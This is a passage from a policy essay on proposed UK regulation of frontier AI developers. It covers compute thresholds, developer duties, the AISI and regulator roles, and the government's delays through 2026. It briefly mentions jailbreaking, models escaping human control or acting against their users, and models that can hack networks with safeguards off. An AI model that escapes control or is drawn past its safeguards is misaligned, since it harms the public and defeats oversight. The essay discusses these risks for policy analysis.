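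A recent disclosure suggests that the fixed threshold misses some of the most important models. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. On the LessWrong forum, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. Another user replied that Anthropic's very largest models may still exceed the threshold. Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

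Reasoning models make training compute an even less reliable measure of ability. They work through a problem in many steps before answering, so part of their ability comes from computing done each time someone uses them, and a training threshold doesn't count this. A developer can therefore improve its product without a larger training run. According to the AI publication Transformer, GPT-5 used less compute than the model before it in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of growth, pretraining would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP.

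The moving threshold would be much easier for a small regulator to manage. If past trends continue, Epoch AI expects developers to release about 11 notable models in 2030 that are within a factor of ten of the largest. By then, 235 would have passed 10²⁶. But a model could drop out of the rules without becoming any safer, because a competitor had trained a bigger one. Companies would also struggle to know where the threshold was, since they generally keep their training compute secret.

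Ritchie and colleagues expect the scope to change and suggest adding other criteria, such as training data, number of users or dangerous capabilities. After the Anthropic disclosure, the definition seems to need a capability criterion from the start. A low compute threshold could trigger reporting to the regulator, with the full duties applying only to models that test as dangerous.

### What would developers have to do?

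The proposal gives developers three duties. They must not impose intolerable risks on society when they develop or deploy a model. They must take measures to prevent anyone from stealing it. And they must give relevant information about it to the regulator, to companies that build products on it and to users.

These requirements are principles-based, so the law would set the required result and let each company choose how to achieve it. To prevent theft, for example, one developer might keep a model on isolated machines while another limited how fast anyone could copy files out of its network, and the regulator would judge whether the protection was good enough. This approach suits a field where methods change every few months, but it makes the law less predictable, because a company may only learn that its protection was inadequate when the regulator says so. The regulator would also need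 staff who understand the systems about as well as the developers do.

The safety duty depends on the word "intolerable", but Ritchie and colleagues do not say who decides what it means. Under the voluntary Seoul commitments, each company sets its own limit. If the law kept that arrangement, a company could comply by setting a lenient limit. If the regulator set the limit, it would have to make judgements that the chapter does not discuss. For instance, GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-protected network when its safeguards are off, but the public version has them on. Neither a compute threshold nor a test of raw capability can settle whether that risk is tolerable, because the answer depends on how often the safeguards fail and how much damage a failure could do.

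The authors do not specify penalties either, or say whether the regulator could delay a release. It is also unclear how the duty to prevent theft would apply to a company that publishes its model for anyone to download. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) lists more specific options, including fines, criminal penalties, delays to release and loss of access to government contracts or to resources such as UK Biobank, a large health database. It is not optimistic about these options, arguing that fines have little effect on companies' behaviour and that the UK could hardly block a release worldwide on its own.

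### Who would enforce the rules?

AISI already has the expertise, so some people want to make it the regulator. Ritchie and colleagues lean against this because companies might cooperate less with a body that could punish them. They add that cooperation could suffer more if the Trump administration treated foreign regulation of American models as overreach. They prefer an arrangement like the one for cybersecurity, where the National Cyber Security Centre provides expertise and other bodies regulate.

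The Tony Blair Institute agrees that AISI should not regulate but would give it a different role. AISI would become legally independent of ministers and report publicly on whether companies were complying. Existing regulators would do most of the enforcing, and ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence until permanent arrangements were in place. A new regulator might follow. The institute warns that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was less effective because the government never made it independent, as it had meant to. AISI is still part of the science department, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

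A third proposal, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), came out of a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It would also make AISI an arm's-length scientific body, but it leaves open whether a new regulator or existing ones should enforce the law. It covers foreign companies in more detail than the other two proposals. The law would apply to any developer whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK, and British authorities would accept safety assurances from trusted regulators abroad where possible. Companies that release their models openly would get free evaluations, to encourage them to take part in the system.

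These proposals are not fully independent of one another. Jakob Mökander and Robert Trager co-wrote both the Tony Blair Institute paper and the Oxford one. Anderljung and Jack Clark of Anthropic are listed as contributors to the Tony Blair Institute paper, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every point.

The chapter's division of labour is the clearest of the three. If AISI publicly reported which companies were breaking the rules, as the Tony Blair Institute suggests, companies would have much the same reason to be wary of it as if it issued the fines. Ministers would be open to political pressure when imposing penalties, as the Tony Blair Institute recognises. An independent regulator is better protected, but not fully, as the government showed when it replaced the head of the competition authority in 2025.

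A weakness of the chapter's version is that companies could give AISI less access if it passed on what it learned from voluntary tests. The regulator would therefore need its own legal power to demand information and testing, so that it did not depend on companies' goodwill towards AISI. The "supervisory powers" in the chapter might include this, but the authors do not say.

### Should the law regulate only how people use AI?

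Ritchie and colleagues answer the argument for regulating only the uses of AI by pointing to the many industries that have rules at several stages. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, doctors must prescribe it properly, and patients may not sell it on. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots also have their own duties.

The comparison with medicines and aircraft shows that rules for makers and rules for users can work together, which supports regulating AI developers. It is weaker evidence that a regulator could do for AI what existing bodies do for those products, and it doesn't show that anyone can certify a model as safe. A drug company tests a medicine for a particular condition at a particular dose, and an aircraft maker meets detailed engineering standards. A general-purpose model has no such defined use, and its abilities change when someone connects it to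 new tools. Regulators can also keep an unapproved drug or aircraft out of service, which is much harder with a model that people can reach online or download.

### Are the risks speculative, and would the rules concentrate power?

Ritchie and colleagues report both criticisms but do not answer either directly. AISI's findings now provide strong evidence that the danger from cyberattacks is not speculative, but much less evidence about biological weapons or losing control of an AI system.

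The worry about power is harder to dismiss. A compute threshold exempts small companies, which helps, and a few firms already dominate the frontier without regulation. But a strict reading of the safety duty could make it very risky to release a powerful model openly, and the best models would then stay with the companies that can afford to run and guard them. The Tony Blair Institute judged in 2024 that open release had so far benefited research and innovation, and it wanted a high standard of evidence before any restriction. The chapter would be stronger if it set a similar standard.

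### Would regulation slow growth?

Ritchie and colleagues respond to the concern that regulation would slow growth by arguing that government can design rules that are not onerous, and that most of the economic gain from AI will probably go to the people and firms that use it, because competition limits what developers can charge. They also suggest that an accident could harm the industry more than regulation would, just as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 damaged public trust in nuclear power.

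The point about users is a good one for Britain, where most frontier models come from abroad, but it can also count against regulation. If gains come from adoption, Britain would lose out from a rule that delayed the best models by six months in the UK alone, even if no British developer suffered. The nuclear comparison is only suggestive, since people may forgive a technology they use every day more readily than a power station. The strongest reply is that the rules would largely require what leading companies have already promised to do. The extra burden should then be small until a company wants to break its promise, which is when the law would be most useful.

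### Would companies leave the UK?

Ritchie and colleagues concede most to the objection that Britain is a small market, and that a developer facing requirements it does not already meet might stop offering its models there. Companies sometimes apply EU rules worldwide because that is easier than running separate versions of a product, which is known as the Brussels Effect. Ritchie and colleagues think a British equivalent is less likely, so they would keep UK duties close to the EU's and to existing international commitments. Caputo and colleagues were more hopeful about a "London Effect". They argued in December 2024 that there was still relatively little international regulation of frontier AI, and that Britain could lead by acting quickly.

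Other jurisdictions have since introduced rules for frontier AI. The EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a month after the chapter was posted. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must also give information to regulators and to companies that build on their models. Together, these requirements closely match the chapter's three duties. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. The California law is weaker on safety than the chapter's proposal could be, because it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

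The threat to leave is therefore less credible than when the chapter was written. A company that left Britain to avoid such duties would still face similar ones in the EU and California, which are much harder markets to abandon. This is true only while British rules stay close to theirs. A demand that no other government made, such as official approval before every release, would make the threat more credible again. The EU and Californian laws have also weakened the case for Britain to regulate as an example to others. The case for a British regulator would now rest mainly on what it could do at home, such as obtaining information directly from developers and acting on a danger to the UK without waiting for the EU or California.

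## What has happened to the frontier AI bill, and what has Ritchie argued since?

Britain still has no regulator of this kind, and the government has not introduced a bill to create one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law on 6 December 2026. Nearly two and a half years earlier, Labour had won an election on a promise to legislate. Ritchie still argues for the bill under his own name, in stronger terms than he used with his co-authors.

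### From manifesto pledge to delay

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, was vaguer. Ministers said they would establish "the appropriate legislation" for these developers but, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, did not fully commit to a bill in that session.

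In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan by Matt Clifford, who had led preparations for the Bletchley summit under Sunak. It proposed investing more in AI infrastructure, improving the workforce's technical skills, using AI more widely to solve public problems, and continuing AISI's testing. Ministers agreed with almost all of its 50 recommendations. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote in his introduction that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate", which was close to Sunak's position before the election.

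In June 2025 ministers delayed the bill again, in favour of a later, "comprehensive" bill that would cover copyright as well as safety. This tied safety to a harder issue. The leading developers had already accepted many of the safety duties voluntarily, but the Lords and the Commons had spent months fighting over copyright without settling it.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing foreign investment may partly explain the slow start, especially investment from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Peter Kyle had demanded binding rules in opposition, but as technology secretary he said that he was dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the British state, and that the government should show them the "statecraft" it had previously kept for other countries. Labour had also promised the highest sustained growth in the G7 group of large rich economies,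 and the Action Plan's foreword said it was hard to imagine reaching that target without AI. Strict rules might discourage investment or slow adoption.

This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from the government's aims and public remarks. The chapter cites no minister or official who said the bill was held back to protect American investment.

### Ritchie's request to see the draft

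Ritchie first commented publicly on the delay in early 2026, soon after the rough date of the next King's Speech became known, in a Substack post titled "The UK should publish its work on frontier AI regulation". In the opening lines, which Reletter reproduces, he asks the government to share its draft frontier AI legislation because "no single person or team has all the answers".

A published draft would have shown how officials answered the questions the chapter left open, such as who decides which risks are intolerable and whether the regulator could delay a release. Developers and researchers could have pointed out faults in the definitions before ministers committed themselves. The government would also have found it harder to drop the bill quietly.

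The parliamentary session that began in 2026 had still not produced a frontier AI bill by December. Starmer resigned in June, and Andy Burnham, another Labour politician, succeeded him that summer.

### "Burnham should regulate AI at the model level"

Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, written while Burnham's government was still a prospect, that it should keep the manifesto promise. He published the piece on his own Substack and told readers that he cares deeply about the Labour party. He called it "my pitch for action" and did not claim to speak for his co-authors or any employer.

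Ritchie wants a dedicated regulator for the largest models and legally binding safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release. He would do this largely by enforcing the voluntary Seoul commitments. Sector regulators would carry on overseeing how people use AI.

Part of Ritchie's case is that regulating developers is more efficient. If the government wants models to resist jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), it can require this of the few companies that build the models, or of thousands of firms that only buy access and can't retrain them. Ritchie compares this to road safety, where the law sets rules for drivers but also requires manufacturers to fit seatbelts.

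He also argues that some harms come from the model itself, so only its developer can prevent them. His examples are a model that starts sexual conversations with children, one that helps someone hack a bank or make a biological weapon, and one that escapes human control. This is too strong for the first example, because a firm that offers a chatbot to children can check ages, filter conversations or choose another model. The argument is much more convincing for a model that acts against the wishes of everyone using it.

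#### Planes and developers' own estimates of the risk

The chapter used aviation as an example of rules at several stages, but Ritchie now uses it to make a point about danger. He imagines engineers who think their own aircraft has a one in five chance of crashing and try to sell it anyway. He argues that the state would then regulate how companies design planes as well as how people use them.

The figure matches the 20 percent chance of "annihilation" estimated by Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Ritchie also cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gives a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Ritchie's concern is that these men believe they might end civilisation and carry on anyway. He does not vouch for their odds, but says that even a 1 percent chance would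 be unconscionable.

The estimates are poor measurements of risk, because they are personal guesses and "really, really badly" need not mean extinction. They are better evidence against self-regulation, since someone who thinks he is endangering everybody should not be the only judge of whether to continue. Ritchie also quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who said that when a company's change to its own rules becomes such a big deal, the subject should be regulated. Clark's remark is more useful than a percentage because it is directly about who should make the rules.

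The comparison with a plane is flawed, though, because an engineer's estimate would describe one aircraft, which a regulator could ground. Musk and Amodei were talking about AI in general, including systems that other companies may build in other countries. Keeping one unsafe model out of Britain would leave most of that risk in place.

#### Who decides when Britain gets a model?

Two events in 2026 led Ritchie to make a new argument about sovereignty. Anthropic decided its Mythos model's hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release, and set up Project Glasswing to choose which businesses would get early access so they could prepare their defences. AISI examined the model, but the British government had no formal say in the plan. Ritchie thinks a regulator accountable to Parliament should have made the decision. Later, after Anthropic released its Fable model, the US government blocked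 people outside America from using it, and Britain had no recourse.

A British regulator could have made more difference with Mythos than with Fable. It might have set conditions for offering Mythos to British firms, or pressed for hospitals and banks to be included, but it could not have overruled Washington on Fable.

Ritchie answers the worry that regulation would leave Britain without access to the best AI. On one version of this objection, if an American model helped someone start a pandemic, the virus would reach Britain even if the model were banned there, and the country would then want the best available AI to find a cure. Ritchie sees some merit in this but thinks it applies mainly where defence is easier than attack. In a pandemic, attack is easier, because an attacker whose virus fails can try again, while people need a vaccine that works at once. A British ban can also keep out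 some other harms. If Britain refused a model that was too easily drawn into sexual talk with children, it would not matter much that America allowed it.

Ritchie's argument applies less well to hacking, because the same ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Narayan (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that AI helped find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments during two government pilots. Losing the best models would therefore weaken British security, even if Ritchie is right about pandemics.

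#### Would companies stop cooperating with AISI?

Ritchie takes this objection seriously. As in the chapter, he would keep AISI and the regulator separate, but he adds strict limits on what they could share. He says financial services solved a similar problem decades ago. AISI already keeps companies' confidential information from the competition and communications regulators.

He adds that the voluntary system may not last. Companies now get free testing from AISI, and its report on Mythos drew attention to the model's abilities as much as its risks. As models become more dangerous, companies may find the results less welcome. If AISI warned a company about a new risk and somebody was later hurt, the warning could help the victim sue for negligence, so the company might prefer not to have its models tested. This is one of the best points in the post, because it shows that avoiding regulation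 does not guarantee AISI access to models either.

#### The political case

The rest of the post is advice to Labour. Ritchie cites polls in which 78 percent of the public wanted government to regulate AI in early 2025, 89 percent wanted an independent AI regulator that December, and 85 percent wanted stronger laws in 2026. Even among the 16 percent most hopeful about AI, 79 percent favoured stronger laws. He thinks a regulator could appeal both to voters drawn to Reform UK, on the right, and to those drawn to the Greens. The questions he reports did not cover whether people would accept slower access to new models in return for regulation.

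He also predicted that every year until 2029 there would be an AI incident unambiguously more salient to the public than Mythos, perhaps a hack on a major public institution that was possible only with AI. By the end of November 2026, attackers had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of similar attacks. The incident resembles Ritchie's example, but investigators had not yet established its cause, let alone that it would have been impossible without AI.

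### What changed between the chapter and the post

Ritchie and his co-authors had already concluded in July 2025 that frontier systems appeared powerful enough to need their own rules, so his basic position has not changed, but he now sees the need as more urgent. He says that the case for Labour's 2024 promise "leaned heavily on hypothetical future AI capabilities", and that those capabilities have now arrived.

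The tone is very different. The chapter weighs options for a general reader, while in the post Ritchie attacks overseas billionaires, warns Labour about rival parties and complains that Britain has stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models.

The post also contains some new ideas. The chapter's safety duty left companies to decide how to avoid intolerable risks, but Ritchie would now make testing before release a legal requirement. He also raises the possibility of stopping some models from being built, and of letting a regulator decide who gets early access to a dangerous one. The post omits the chapter's compute threshold and its duty to protect models from theft, so anyone drafting a bill would still need the chapter for those.

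Ritchie's position has shifted most on Britain's leverage. The chapter warned that companies might leave so small a market, and favoured keeping UK duties close to the EU's. Ritchie now argues that a regulator would increase Britain's bargaining power, because Britain could choose which models to accept, and that acting alone would give it more to trade in later negotiations. This works only if companies want British customers enough to make concessions, and he offers no evidence on how much they do.

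### What has Burnham's government done?

For its first few months the new government avoided a firm answer. In a 23 September letter to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

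On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. He also disclosed that officials had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government to "retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and AISI was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the weeks of work needed to keep that access support Ritchie's view that voluntary access is fragile.

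#### Powers in the Cyber Bill

Ministers then turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, which tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment that would help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

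In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) described a much broader power in a government clause tabled at about the same time. In her reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refused. The power could apply to a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model, because the developer might then count as a critical supplier.

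Smith was writing as a critic, and ministers might use such a power sparingly. If her reading is right, the clause would give the state some of the tools that Ritchie wants. But ministers would control them, and could use them only where there was a link to an essential service. An independent frontier regulator could examine a model before an essential service had bought it. The Cyber Bill had not yet passed on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office promised that it would.

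#### International agreement first

On the same day, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He called for international agreement on four guardrails: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes to turn these aims into a "Manchester Compact".

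The guardrails have much in common with the duties in the chapter, but in Britain Burnham only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that by 2 December the policy was to seek international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation in Britain. Ritchie had argued in the summer against waiting for slow international processes.

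Reynolds went further on 6 December. He told the BBC that a law could lead to Britain losing access to frontier models, and he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, as Constantin reported. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). His concern about losing access differs from the chapter's suggestion in 2025 that ministers feared losing investment.

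His claim that no single country could pass such a law is hard to accept, since California and New York have each passed one on their own. The concern about access is better supported. Smith cites GovAI research which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. Heavier European rules may explain part of that difference. But staying unregulated has not secured full access for the UK. Companies delayed or withheld releases there even though it had no frontier AI law, and the ban on Fable came from Washington.

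### What else have parliamentarians proposed?

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, was the most detailed challenge to ministers. In it, MPs from three parties identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The government has no legal right of access to models and no power to restrict or halt a release. It has not made incident reporting mandatory or defined which risks are acceptable.

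Ritchie's regulator could fill several of these gaps, but the committee's programme also covers compensation for victims, protection for whistleblowers and controls on how companies use models internally before release. Alongside targeted regulation, the MPs suggest that Britain may need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. After Reynolds rejected a law, Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

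Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a different kind of regulator. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, reintroduced in March 2025, would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Ministers would have to make rules requiring businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to appoint a responsible officer and allow independent audits. People who train AI would have to tell the authority what third-party data they had used. A small firm that uses AI to screen job applicants could face duties under this bill, whereas under Ritchie's plan it would answer only to its existing regulators. Holmes's bill does more to address bias and copyright, but it is not designed around the dangers of a few very powerful models.

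Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Ritchie's priority is to supervise the powerful models that companies already sell. He accepts that a regulator might have to block companies from building some models, but he says he is not against AI and wants Britain to adopt it quickly. Like Holmes's bill, Sobel's is unlikely to become law without government support.

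These proposals overlap with the chapter, but MPs and ministers may not have drawn on it. Researchers had been discussing rules for frontier developers since 2023, and the printed book came out only in June 2026. Constantin, citing the Guardian, reported that government officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, a problem Ritchie and his co-authors raised in 2025. Ritchie proposes keeping the regulator and AISI separate, but Reynolds has ruled out the law that would test this approach.
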